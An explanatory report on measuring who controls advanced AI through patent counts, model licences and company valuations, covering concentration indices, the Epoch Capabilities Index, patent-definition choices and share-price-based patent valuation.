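# Patents, Model Rights and Company Valuations as Indicators of Who Controls Advanced AI

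## What has to be measured: capability, control and concentration

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) publish little about their strongest systems and never release some of them. Forecasters, regulators and researchers who want to know which organisations have the most capable AI, and how few there are, therefore use records that are easier to obtain: patents, the legal and contractual rights over AI models, and the prices investors pay for the companies' shares. Each is an indicator, an observable quantity from which people infer something they cannot observe directly. Its validity is the degree to which it measures what its users think it measures.

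Much of the interest comes from competition policy. In July 2024 the American, British and European competition authorities issued a joint statement raising concerns about concentrated control of the inputs AI needs. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in their working paper *Concentrating Intelligence*, call the statement a rare step and add a larger worry. They argue that if AI systems came to perform any mental task a person can, concentration in the market for AI models would probably let whoever controlled the systems accumulate power in politics as well as in business.

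Here, AI capability means what an organisation's best AI systems can do, whether or not it has released them. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains models at or near the highest measured capability. Control is the practical power to run, change, withhold or license a system. Concentration is the degree to which a few organisations hold most of something, which has to be named each time.

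### Capability, rights, control and profit

If a laboratory trains a model, keeps its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) on its own servers and sells access, it has the capable model, owns the rights over it, controls its use and profits from it. These roles are often split between different parties.

One example is Composer 2, a programming model that the software company Cursor launched in March 2026. Users noticed references in it to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI. Cursor had not mentioned Kimi at launch. It then confirmed that it had started from Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, though one of its vice-presidents said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing that went into the final product. Moonshot added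 in a public reply, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, that Cursor accessed Kimi through a third company, Fireworks AI, which hosted the training and running of the model under an authorised commercial partnership.

The capability was partly Moonshot's work and partly Cursor's, though anyone ranking laboratories from the launch announcement would have credited the whole model to Cursor. Any rights in the base model began with Moonshot. Fireworks AI ran the machines, and Cursor decided what its customers could do with the model. Some of the profit could go to SpaceX, which in April 2026 obtained the right either to acquire Cursor for $60 billion or to pay $10 billion for its joint work with Cursor, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

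Control is harder to see from outside than capability or concentration, partly because it can belong to someone with no stake in the company. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the developer Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. The government acquired no shares, patents or weights, yet it had the power to withhold the models. Anthropic still had the power to change them, so control can be split between parties.

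### What rights and prices might reveal

Three kinds of intellectual property are relevant to AI, as are the licences that let others use them. A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, normally for 20 years from filing. In exchange, the owner must publicly describe how the invention works. Patent offices usually publish an application about 18 months after filing.

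A trade secret is commercially valuable information that the law protects only while its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Training methods, data mixtures and unreleased weights are all well suited to this protection. There is no register of trade secrets, so outsiders cannot count them.

Copyright protects original expression, such as source code and prose. It is unsettled whether it also protects model weights, which are produced by an automated training process. Copyright also bears on training data. The New York Times, for example, has sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles to train models.

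A licence is a rights holder's permission to use something on stated conditions. Meta let anyone download its Llama models for free, but Korinek and Vipra note that its licence covered only companies with fewer than 700 million monthly users, which shut out rival social networks. Private agreements can also transfer capability between companies without any change of owner. Google (2026) announced jointly with Apple that Apple's next foundation models would be based on Google's Gemini, while Apple's AI features would keep running on Apple's devices and servers.

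Private companies are usually measured by their post-money valuation, which is the value implied by the price investors paid in the latest funding round, including the new money. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion in October 2024. That valuation was based on the price investors paid for roughly 4 per cent of the company, assuming the $157 billion includes the new money. Listed companies are measured by market capitalisation, which is the share price multiplied by the number of shares outstanding and changes as the shares trade.

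The case for using these records is reasonable. Patents are public and dated, and they name an owner, which is why people rank companies by patent count. Prices combine the judgements of many people who lose money when they are wrong, and investors in a private round may see technical results that no other outsider has seen. But investors are buying a claim on future profit, which may come from a large sales force or a captive customer base as well as from a better model. A price also applies to a whole company, so Korinek and Vipra had to leave Google DeepMind, then the maker of the second-ranked model, out of their chart of AI laboratories' valuations. The laboratory is part of Alphabet and has no public valuation of its own.

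### Counting concentration

The standard measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all holders. Shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent give

$$40^2 + 30^2 + 20^2 + 10^2 = 1{,}600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3{,}000.$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of holders' percentage shares, so large holders get extra weight. If four holders have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the HHI is 3,000, and the largest holder contributes more than half of it. A single holder of everything gives 10,000, and *n* equal holders give 10,000 divided by *n*, so an HHI of 3,000 is as concentrated as a field of about 3.3 equal holders. If the two smallest holders merged, the index would rise to 3,400.

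The U.S. Department of Justice's definition, *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, classes markets between 1,000 and 1,800 points as moderately concentrated and those above 1,800 as highly concentrated. In a highly concentrated market, the American authorities presume that a merger adding more than 100 points is likely to increase market power. They wrote these thresholds for sales in a market, so 1,800 may not mean the same for patents. The index also doesn't show who the largest holders are, and it would not change if the largest and smallest holders swapped places.

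Figures that Korinek and Vipra collected show how heavily the HHI depends on which shares are measured. At the end of 2023 OpenAI took 39 per cent of spending on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like), Microsoft 30 per cent and Google 7 per cent. Those three shares give an HHI of 2,470, and the remaining 24 per cent could add at most 576. But Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. If that spending is credited to the maker of the underlying model, OpenAI's share becomes 69 per cent and the HHI at least 4,810. One bank estimated that Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, which would put the HHI for those chips above 9,600. All three HHI figures describe the same industry at about the same time. To choose between the first two, an analyst would first have to decide whether Microsoft or OpenAI controlled the models that Microsoft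 sold.

### The reference measure of capability

Judging whether an indicator tracks capability requires comparing it with a more direct measure. The most convenient is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single score for each model. Individual benchmarks are less useful for comparing models because strong models soon score near 100 per cent on the easy ones, weak models score near zero on the hard ones, and two models have often been tested on different benchmarks.

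Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that each model *m* has one capability number *C* and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and that

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big),$$

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores about 73 per cent, and a model two units above it about 88. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known results, which in the paper were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models that have taken some of the same tests link the others together, much as common opponents let one compare chess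 players who have never met.

Only the difference between capability and difficulty enters the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes the published scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 of 2025 at 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, a share of capability has no meaning, and neither does an HHI computed from ECI scores. On the published scale, GPT-5 would hold 54 per cent of the two models' combined points. Subtracting 100 from every score would raise that to 62.5 per cent without changing anything of substance.

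Gaps between scores can be converted into time. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a developer seven points behind the leader is about half a year behind. Small gaps deserve little weight because the scores are uncertain. The 90 per cent confidence interval for OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the models in that estimate, is about five points wide, or about four months of progress.

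Ho and colleagues concede that capability is not really one-dimensional, which limits how far a single score can be trusted. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on one that uses images. The index's scores do line up well (an R² of 0.85) with a separate measure, the length of task a model can complete, although that measure also comes from a suite of test tasks. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, paid for the paper and supplied two of its authors, but Epoch AI describes the index as its own independent product.

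The ECI's main limit is coverage. To be included, a model needs results on at least four benchmarks, which come from Epoch AI's own tests, independent leaderboards and developers' reports. If outsiders cannot test a model, it can be included only if its developer publishes scores, and nobody else can check them. A developer's capability also includes its unreleased systems, so for a secretive developer the ECI is closer to a lower bound than to a measurement.

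Even a released model can be hard to test. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's filters on Claude Fable 5 refused many scientific and security-related prompts or passed them to an older, weaker model. On one test of graduate-level science, Fable 5 scored 93 per cent and came second when the older model answered the refused questions. When the testers counted refusals as failures, it scored 56 per cent and came 94th. Mythos 5, the version without those safeguards, was not publicly released, and independent testers could not evaluate it.

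### How quickly GPT-4's lead disappeared

In the first draft of their paper, circulated in September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 had a significant technological lead. By November 2024 they counted 16 laboratories with models that surpassed the original GPT-4. They measured this with a public leaderboard on which people pick the better of two models' answers to the same request. The top model, also OpenAI's, would beat the second-ranked about 55 per cent of the time and the fourth-ranked about 58 per cent. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

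The 16 laboratories counted had cleared a bar that was by then 20 months old, and many were still well short of the frontier. Leads at the frontier itself still look short-lived. GPT-4 topped the ECI for roughly a year from March 2023, and no later model has held the top for much more than three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes of leader since February 2024 and a median stay of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o3-pro followed its own o3, so some of those changes were probably between models from the same company, and first place has passed between companies less often.

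By November 2024, OpenAI's technical lead had nearly gone, but it still had a significant lead in users and revenue. Korinek and Vipra expect the high fixed cost of training to favour concentration in future, so the dispersal they recorded may not be permanent.

### Four tests for an indicator

The cases that follow use the same criteria to assess every indicator. The most obvious criterion is whether the indicator tracks capability, meaning that organisations that score higher have better models and that their scores rise when their models improve. Size is the usual confounder. Large companies tend to have more patents, higher valuations and more computing power, so an indicator can correlate with capability across companies and still not show which of two large companies has the better models.

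An indicator should also identify the party in control. A patent register identifies the recorded owner and a stock exchange identifies the listed parent company, but the Composer 2 episode showed that neither is necessarily the organisation that decides how people use a model.

The indicators also differ in how quickly they reflect changes. A patent application usually takes 18 months to become public. At 14 ECI points a year, the frontier advances about 21 points in that time, slightly more than the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. A share price can react within minutes, but only to what traders have learned.

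The last consideration is manipulation, meaning how easily a company could move the indicator without changing what its systems can do. The ECI can be manipulated because developers can train for the benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. Companies have more reason to manipulate an indicator once something depends on it. For example, a regulator who attached duties to patent counts would give companies a reason to file fewer patents, or to file them through subsidiaries.

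## League tables of AI patents

A league table of AI patents ranks organisations by how many AI inventions they have patented or applied to patent. One well-known table comes from *Inventing AI* (2026) by IFI CLAIMS, a company that sells patent data. *Inventing AI* counts 209,518 AI patent applications worldwide in 2025 and puts Samsung first with 2,162, followed by Huawei with 1,822 and Google with 1,672. In the United States, Samsung filed 682, Google 671, Microsoft 585, IBM 460, Nvidia 401 and Qualcomm 300. OpenAI and Anthropic are far down the list, with 35 and eight applications worldwide. Patent offices granted 107,279 AI patents in 2025, mostly on applications from earlier years. That was 83 per cent more than three years before, according to IFI CLAIMS's *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026).

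Samsung is not a frontier developer, yet it ranks above every company that is, so this table is a poor measure of AI capability. It may still measure something useful, but what it measures depends on its compiler's choices, most of which can change the order.

### From patent documents to a ranking

Patent offices have no official category for AI, so anyone compiling a league table has to define one. The simplest method is to search patent texts for keywords such as "neural network". Another is to use the codes that patent offices give each document to mark its technical field. The main AI code, G06N 3, covers "computing arrangements based on biological models", which in practice means neural networks. *Owning the Intelligence* (Santarlasci, Rungi and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI patents worldwide, points out that codes lag behind new technology, while ambiguous keywords can bring in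 many irrelevant patents. IFI CLAIMS combines the two methods.

The third method is to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples. The US Patent and Trademark Office used this method to build its Artificial Intelligence Patent Dataset. Its staff collected a seed set of patents that four classification systems all connect with one of eight AI technologies, such as computer vision or speech. They added an "anti-seed" set of patents unrelated to AI and trained a model to tell the two sets apart. The model then gave every other patent a probability of being about AI. Users choose their own cut-off. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation by Financial Innovators* (Timmerman, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff paper, uses 86 per cent.

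The classifier's accuracy is disputed. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, put its precision (the share of flagged patents that really concern AI) at 40.5 per cent and its recall (the share of real AI patents that it flags) at 37.5 per cent. On those figures, for every 100 real AI patents, it would find about 38 and wrongly add about 55 others. Fang and colleagues trained their own classifier on the Office's labelled examples and report a precision of 97.0 per cent and a recall of 91.3 per cent. They tested it on examples held back from the same curated set, so it may do less well on borderline patents. Their criticism of the Office's classifier may also be partly out of date, because the Office has revised its dataset and Timmerman describes the revision as using a newer kind of language model.

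League tables also differ in the unit they count. A company that wants protection in the United States, Europe and China has to apply in each, so one invention can produce several documents. Compilers who want to count inventions group these documents into patent families. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and related rights, counts families, whereas IFI CLAIMS counts applications. IFI CLAIMS reports that generative AI made up 23 per cent of AI applications in 2025, while WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) gives 8.7 per cent of AI patent families. The two also define generative AI differently, so the unit is probably not the main reason for the gap.

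The compiler then has to match each assignee, the recorded owner, to a parent company. Santarlasci and colleagues assign a patent to a parent that holds more than half of the applicant, but the ownership database has no information on the applicant for about 17 per cent of their AI patents. Matching can change which company ranks first. In agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence, IFI CLAIMS ranks Nvidia first worldwide with 225 applications and Google second with 222. *El mercado de patentes de IA superó en 2025 las 100.000 concedidas* (2026), a report on the same data in the Spanish newspaper El Periódico, lists Google's subsidiary DeepMind separately among the leading applicants. If DeepMind had more than three applications, as its place among the leaders implies, adding them to Google's would put Google's parent, Alphabet, ahead of Nvidia.

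A plain count gives a trivial patent the same weight as an important one, so researchers often weight each patent by its forward citations, the references that later patents make to it. One common method divides a patent family's citations by the average for families of the same year and field, so a family with twice the average counts as 2.

Finally, a single year's count says little about accumulated experience, so researchers add the years together and let old patents lose value. For company *i* in year *t*, the stock *K* is

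$$K_{i,t} = (1-\delta)\,K_{i,t-1} + P_{i,t},$$

where *P* is the number of new families, weighted or not, and *δ* is the yearly rate of depreciation. Economists often set *δ* at 15 per cent, which is a convention rather than a measurement.

Suppose two companies start with no patents. Company A files 100 patent families a year, each with half the average number of citations. Company B files 20 in the first year, 40 in the second and 80 in the third, each with one and a half times the average.

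| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A: new families | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A: stock without weights | 100 | 185 | 257 |
| A: stock with citation weights | 50 | 92.5 | 129 |
| B: new families | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| B: stock without weights | 20 | 57 | 128 |
| B: stock with citation weights | 30 | 85.5 | 193 |

A's unweighted stock in the third year is 0.85 × 185 + 100, or about 257, twice B's. With citation weights, B's stock is 50% larger than A's. Both rankings are calculated correctly from the same six filing figures, and a company could cite either in a press release.

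### Four definitions of an AI patent

*Measuring artificial intelligence* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2025) applies four definitions of AI to the patents that the US office granted from 1990 to 2019, to find out how much the definition matters. For each definition, it counts the patents, identifies the leading companies and calculates the HHI. The table below converts the HHI from the paper's 0-to-1 scale to the 10,000-point scale.

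| Definition | How it selects patents | Patents | Share of top four companies | HHI |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keywords | Terms such as "machine learning" and "robot systems" | 54,145 | 11.7% | 70 |
| Science | Citations to AI research | 178,004 | 17.4% | 120 |
| WIPO | Keywords combined with classification codes | 158,652 | 16.2% | 110 |
| US Patent Office | Machine-learning classifier | 595,047 | 17.7% | 140 |

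Depending on the definition, AI patents made up between 3 and 17 per cent of all US patents granted in 2019. Of the roughly 732,000 patents that met at least one of the four definitions, only 10,062 (1.37 per cent) met all four. The overlap is small partly because the keyword definition covers so few patents. Even if every keyword patent had also met the other three definitions, the overlap could not have exceeded 7.4 per cent. In fact, fewer than one in five keyword patents met the other three.

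The measured trend also depends on the definition of an AI patent. In the same patent office's records, AI patenting accelerated in the 2010s according to the keyword and WIPO methods, but grew more slowly than before according to the other two.

IBM and Microsoft come first and second under every definition, and Google is always in the top five. Lower down, the companies listed depend on the definition. The keyword list includes robotics, so the Japanese robot maker Fanuc and the car maker Honda appear in its top ten and in no other. Apple appears only under the science definition, which is also the only one that leaves out Samsung.

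The gaps can be even larger in comparisons between countries. Fang and colleagues identify 651,630 AI patents that China's patent office granted between 2010 and 2023. Santarlasci and colleagues credit organisations in China with 220,463 for the same years. The first figure includes patents that foreigners obtained in China and the second leaves out patents with missing records, but neither seems likely to explain a threefold difference. Most of it probably comes from what each team counted as AI.

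### Low concentration, whichever definition is used

All four HHI values are far below the 1,000-point threshold for moderate concentration, although the HHI doubles between the narrowest of Hötte and colleagues' definitions and the broadest. An HHI of 140 is equivalent to about 71 holders with equal shares. IBM alone, which held about 9 per cent of companies' AI patents under the Patent Office's definition, accounts for more than half of those 140 points. Hötte and colleagues describe AI patents as concentrated among a few firms, and four companies did hold up to 18 per cent of them. The study also found no consistent rise in concentration over three decades.

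Their data end before the boom in generative AI, but the IFI CLAIMS figures allow a rough check for 2025. Samsung's 2,162 applications were 1.03 per cent of the worldwide total. No holder had a larger share, so the HHI cannot exceed 103. By contrast, Korinek and Vipra's figures for spending on generative AI gave an HHI of at least 2,470.

Both figures can be right because they measure different activities. A car maker can patent a method for recognising pedestrians, or a bank a way of detecting fraud, without the computing budget that a frontier model needs. Thousands of organisations do such work. A regulator who relied on patent counts would therefore see a crowded field even if only three companies could train the strongest models.

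Fang and colleagues find that American AI patenting is concentrated among large private companies, with IBM, Microsoft, Google and Amazon prominent in nearly every subfield. In China, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei patent heavily, but so do universities and state-owned enterprises. A ranking of companies can therefore make a country look weaker than it is when many different institutions hold its patents.

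AI patents are also concentrated by type of company. In the worldwide data of Santarlasci and colleagues, multinationals made up 23 per cent of the organisations with AI patents between 2010 and 2023 but held 56 per cent of the patents. On average, each multinational held about 20 patents and each purely national organisation held fewer than five.

The choice of statistic can also reverse a result. Timmerman's paper compares banks, other financial institutions and non-financial companies that held finance-related patents from 2000 to 2020. It uses both the HHI and the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every company holds the same number of patents and approaches 1 when one company holds nearly all of them. Banks had the highest HHI at the start of the period, and the HHI of non-financial companies was 88 per cent lower. But banks had a lower Gini coefficient than non-financial companies,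 at about 0.31 compared with 0.61.

The number of companies explains much of this. Three banks with equal holdings have an HHI of 3,333 and a Gini coefficient of 0. If ten of 1,000 companies share 90 per cent of the patents equally and the others share the rest, the HHI is only about 810, but the Gini coefficient is 0.89. Timmerman's sample covers only holders of finance-related patents, so the figures can't be generalised to all AI developers. The HHI is still the better of the two statistics for judging who controls advanced AI, because hundreds of start-ups with one patent each would raise the Gini coefficient without making the leading companies any more dominant.

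### Why Samsung, IBM or Baidu can come first

The most obvious reason is breadth of products. Samsung makes phones, televisions, household appliances and chips, and AI features in any of them can lead to patents. When IFI CLAIMS counts only generative AI, Samsung falls to fifth and Google moves up to first. WIPO's count of generative AI patents shows the same effect in other industries. Its *Top Generative AI Patent Trends in 2025* (2026) ranks Ping An, an insurance company, third; Baidu, a search company, fourth; and the State Grid Corporation of China, an electricity company, sixth. Baidu develops its own language models, but IFI CLAIMS finds that its AI patents, apart from those on neural networks, are mostly about information retrieval.

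Companies also have different patenting habits. IBM received more US patents of all kinds than anyone else for 29 years in a row, then deliberately became more selective. By 2025 it had fallen to eleventh, according to IFI CLAIMS's *U.S. Patent Applications Decrease Dramatically One Year After Reaching Record High* (2026). Its research probably didn't decline as quickly as its rank. Samsung came first in 2025 with 7,054 grants, and neither Nvidia nor Meta reached the top 50.

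A change in filing habits can also move a company up the table, and the clearest case is SoftBank, a Japanese investment and telecommunications group. SoftBank is now the largest holder of generative AI patent families, with 2,985. WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity* reports that SoftBank filed virtually all of them in 2023 and that they were published in 2025. Tencent follows with 2,702, Ping An with 2,240 and Baidu with 1,902, according to IPWatchdog's *China Figures Prominently in WIPO Report Showing Generative AI Patent Activity Tripling* (2026). Alphabet, the leading American owner, has 1,083, so SoftBank filed almost three times as many inventions in one year as WIPO counts for Alphabet over more than a decade.

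WIPO connects the filings with SoftBank's wider move into AI, including its investment in data centres. That may explain why the company wanted patents, but it is weak evidence that SoftBank has better models than Alphabet. The episode also shows that a company with enough money can file enough applications to top the table within a year, and that outsiders will learn about it roughly two years later.

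Chinese local authorities long paid companies and universities to file patents, and official plans set numerical targets. In 2021, the national patent office told the authorities to phase out the payments by 2025. These policies probably inflated older counts, but they are a less convincing explanation for the recent surge. Business Standard's *India ranks fifth in GenAI patent filings; China at top* reports 43,383 generative AI patents for China in 2024 and 2025 together, more than the 38,210 of the preceding decade, even though the payments were supposed to be ending by then. Targets and promotion rules may still encourage universities and state-owned companies to file.

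### Volume and quality

China accounts for over 70 per cent of the world's generative AI patents, so any comparison of countries depends heavily on how much the average Chinese patent is worth. Critics of patent counts rely mainly on citations. Santarlasci and colleagues conclude that China leads in volume while the United States leads in citation impact. Fang and colleagues find that Chinese AI inventors draw more heavily on recent American technology than American inventors do on Chinese technology.

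Critics can also point to where applicants seek protection. Applying abroad costs money, so companies that do it presumably expect the invention to be worth something there. Mondaq's *Global AI Patent Surge*, a summary of WIPO's findings for patent lawyers, reports that only about 9 per cent of generative AI filings in 2025 belonged to families with applications in two or more jurisdictions. It attributes this to Chinese applicants filing mostly at home and to many portfolios still being too young to have been extended abroad. The second reason weakens the critics' case for now, but their case will be much stronger if the Chinese families of 2024 and 2025 are still purely domestic in a few years.

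Citations also take years to accumulate, which makes citation weights least dependable for large language models, the technology that matters most here. In Hötte and colleagues' data, the average gap between a patent and the later patents citing it was between nine and ten years, and most patents on large language models are far younger than that. Comparing each patent with others from the same year removes the average disadvantage, but a difference between one citation and three may still be chance.

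Fang and colleagues also give some reason to take the Chinese patent totals seriously. Chinese private companies are more likely to cite patents from universities and state-owned enterprises than patents from other private companies, which would be surprising if those institutions filed mainly to satisfy officials. In the United States, by contrast, most citations of university patents come from other academic institutions. In both countries, the stock market also values AI patents more highly than other patents. None of this shows that the average Chinese patent matches the average American one.

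A more basic objection, which applies to every country, is that most AI patents have little to do with frontier systems. By WIPO's count, generative AI accounts for under 9 per cent of all AI patent families, and only some of those cover language models. Business Standard reports 20,900 language-model families between 2014 and 2025, roughly a fifth of the generative AI families published in that time. Another 18,800 covered generative adversarial networks, an older technique for producing images. A ranking restricted to language models would at least concern the right technology, but it would still miss whatever their developers keep secret.

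### Research direction and technical depth

Defenders of patent data usually make a weaker claim than that it ranks companies by capability. Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026) presents filings as an indication of where companies direct their research, which is more plausible. A company pays for each application and has to describe a specific invention, so the mix of its patents is some evidence of its priorities. IFI CLAIMS finds that OpenAI's patents are mostly about language, while image and video recognition is among Nvidia's main areas. It also says that the patent classification code for neural networks was on its annual list of the fastest-growing technologies for years while generative AI was developing out of public view. IFI CLAIMS sells patent data and advises investors to study patents, but this claim is easy to check and, if correct, impressive. The list would have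 shown readers which technology was growing, though not which company would make the best use of it.

Claims about trends also need care. According to IFI CLAIMS, agentic AI now makes up 15 per cent of American AI applications, up from 7 per cent in its previous study. Yet it also reports that American agentic applications rose by 40 per cent over two years, while American AI applications as a whole levelled off. That rise would increase a 7 per cent share to only about 10 per cent. Axios, using IFI's data, gives a two-year rise of 62 per cent, which would increase the share to about 11 per cent. The rest of the increase to 15 per cent may come from a change in the keywords and codes, or from a gap of more than two years between the studies. "Agent" has also become a fashionable word, so a keyword-based definition will include inventions that applicants would have described differently a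 few years ago.

A large stock of patents, built up over decades, can be read as evidence of technical experience that a newcomer can't quickly copy. At most, such experience seems to help a company that also decides to spend heavily on training large models, and patent counts don't measure that decision. Google ranks in the top five under all four of Hötte and colleagues' definitions and has frontier models today. IBM held more American AI patents than any other company from 1990 to 2019 under all four definitions, but it is not a frontier developer.

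New patent filings are more useful than cumulative totals for tracking the direction of research. Patents on language models outnumbered those on generative adversarial networks by five to one in 2025, but WIPO's 2026 update was the first to show language models ahead in the cumulative total, more than three years after the release of ChatGPT.

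## Valuing AI patents by share-price reactions

Besides counting patents or weighting them by citations, researchers can weight them by estimated monetary value. In *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2017) estimated the value of about 1.8 million American patents from how each owner's share price moved in the days after the grant. Their estimates measure private value, the present value of the extra profit a company can expect from its monopoly on the invention, and exclude benefits to customers or to science.

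### From a share-price move to a patent value

The US Patent and Trademark Office issues patents on Tuesdays and lists them publicly the same day, so investors learn then which applications succeeded. Kogan and colleagues found slightly heavier trading in the owner's shares around the grant, mostly within the first two days. They therefore measure the share's return from Tuesday to Thursday and subtract the stock market's return. The result, *R*, is a simple kind of abnormal return, the part of a price move that the general market does not explain.

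Most of *R* still has nothing to do with the patent, because other news about the company arrives in the same three days. Kogan and colleagues treat *R* as the sum of two parts that nobody can observe separately:

$$R = v + \varepsilon,$$

where *v* is the patent's value as a fraction of the company's market capitalisation and *ε* is noise. They assume that the noise follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. They also assume that *v* is never negative and follows the right-hand half of a normal distribution centred on zero.

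To find out how much of the movement is patent news, they compare price moves after grants with price moves at other times. Squared returns are only about 1.5 per cent larger after grants. This gives a signal-to-noise ratio, *δ*, of 0.0145, which means that patent news accounts for about 1.45 per cent of the variance. The best estimate of *v* for a given *R* is then

$$E[v \mid R] = \delta R + \sqrt{\delta}\,\sigma_\varepsilon\,\frac{\phi(z)}{\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{\sqrt{\delta}\,R}{\sigma_\varepsilon}.$$

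Here *σ_ε* is the standard deviation of the noise in that company's three-day returns that year, *φ(z)* is the height of the standard normal curve at *z*, and *Φ(z)* is the area under the curve to the left of *z*.

The next step corrects for what investors already expected. Around 56 per cent of American applications succeeded between 1991 and 2001. If investors knew what an invention was worth and gave it a 56 per cent chance of a patent, the share price already included 56 per cent of the patent's value before the grant. The grant adds only the remaining 44 per cent, so Kogan and colleagues divide by 0.44, which is the same as multiplying by 2.27. They then divide the total equally among all the patents the company received that day and multiply by its market capitalisation to get dollars:

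$$\xi = \frac{1}{1-\bar{\pi}} \times \frac{1}{N} \times E[v \mid R] \times M.$$

In this formula, *ξ* is the estimated value of each patent, *π̄* is the average probability of success (0.56), *N* is the number of patents the company received that day, and *M* is its market capitalisation the day before.

Take an invented company with a market capitalisation of $100 billion and noise of 4 per cent. It receives ten patents on a Tuesday. By Thursday its shares have risen 2.5 per cent and the market 0.5 per cent, so *R* is 2 per cent. The filter gives

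$$E[v \mid R] = 0.029\% + 0.366\% = 0.395\%,$$

which is $395 million. Multiplying by 2.27 gives about $900 million for the day, or $90 million per patent.

The first term, which depends directly on the share-price reaction, makes up less than a tenth of the total. The second term would be about as large if the share price had not moved. An extra percentage point of return adds only about 0.005 percentage points to the filtered value. If the shares had fallen 2 per cent against the market, the estimate would still have been $85 million per patent.

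### Evidence that the values mean something

The filter removes most of the share-price reaction, so Kogan and colleagues used citations to test whether the estimates still contain information about patents. Patents with higher estimated values later receive more citations. To check that the method itself did not produce this link, they gave every patent a random grant date in the same year and recalculated all the values, repeating this 500 times. The link to citations disappeared with the false dates, so the real dates carry some information.

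The estimates also help to predict company growth. When a company's patent output, weighted by these values, was one standard deviation higher, the company grew by an extra 2.5 to 4.6 per cent over five years, depending on the measure of size. When its competitors' output was one standard deviation higher, it grew by 2.7 to 5.1 per cent less. Citation-weighted counts showed no similar harm from competitors' patents, which is a good reason to weight patents by their estimated monetary value when studying which companies will gain business from others.

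Individual cases are more striking, though they rest on the raw share-price reaction. In 1990 Genex, a small biotechnology company, received a patent on a type of engineered protein, and its shares beat the market by 67 per cent in three days. A patent lawyer said at the time that the patent's claims would dominate the whole industry. In 2001 Amazon's shares rose 34 per cent in the two days after it received a patent on personal recommendations based on shopping carts.

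Kogan and colleagues contrast these with an IBM patent on a system for reserving aeroplane toilets. Its citations placed it in the top fifth of patents from its year, but IBM later let it lapse. They say their method would assign it little economic value because IBM's return over the three days was slightly negative. This is less convincing after applying the filter, since a slightly negative return barely lowers the estimate.

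### How a rising share price raises patent values

Market capitalisation multiplies everything else in the formula. If *R*, the noise and the number of patents stay the same, then

$$\frac{\xi_{\text{after}}}{\xi_{\text{before}}} = \frac{M_{\text{after}}}{M_{\text{before}}}.$$

If a company's share price doubles during a stock-market boom, the estimated value of its next patent will double too, even if the invention is no better than the last one.

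An invention worth a given number of dollars should move the share price of a company twice as large by only half as much. With unfiltered returns, this smaller movement would cancel out the effect of the company's size on the estimate, but with the filter it hardly does so because the estimate responds so weakly to *R*. The table continues the invented example, with noise of 4 per cent and ten patents in every case.

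| Invented case | Return against the market | Market capitalisation | Estimated value per patent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original example | +2% | $100 billion | $90 million |
| No reaction | 0% | $100 billion | $87 million |
| Shares fall | −2% | $100 billion | $85 million |
| Share price has doubled, same reaction | +2% | $200 billion | $180 million |
| Share price has doubled, half the reaction | +1% | $200 billion | $177 million |

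The same pattern appears in the real data. Kogan and colleagues report that a patent's technology class, grant year and citations together explain 20.5 per cent of the variation in estimated values (on a logarithmic scale). Adding the owner's market capitalisation raises that to 70.7 per cent. Before adjusting for company size, a patent with twice as many citations has an estimated value about 13 per cent higher. Among patents the same company received in the same year, the difference is about 0.3 per cent.

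Some of this scaling may occur because inventions are worth more to larger companies. A company with a billion customers can earn more from a slightly better search algorithm than a company with a thousand. Kogan and colleagues also checked whether patent grants move large companies' share prices less, in percentage terms, and found similar effects at every size except among the smallest companies. This gives some support to treating a patent's value as a fraction of its owner's value. But the estimate then measures the owner's commercial reach as much as the invention, and an indicator of AI capability has to remove the effect of reach.

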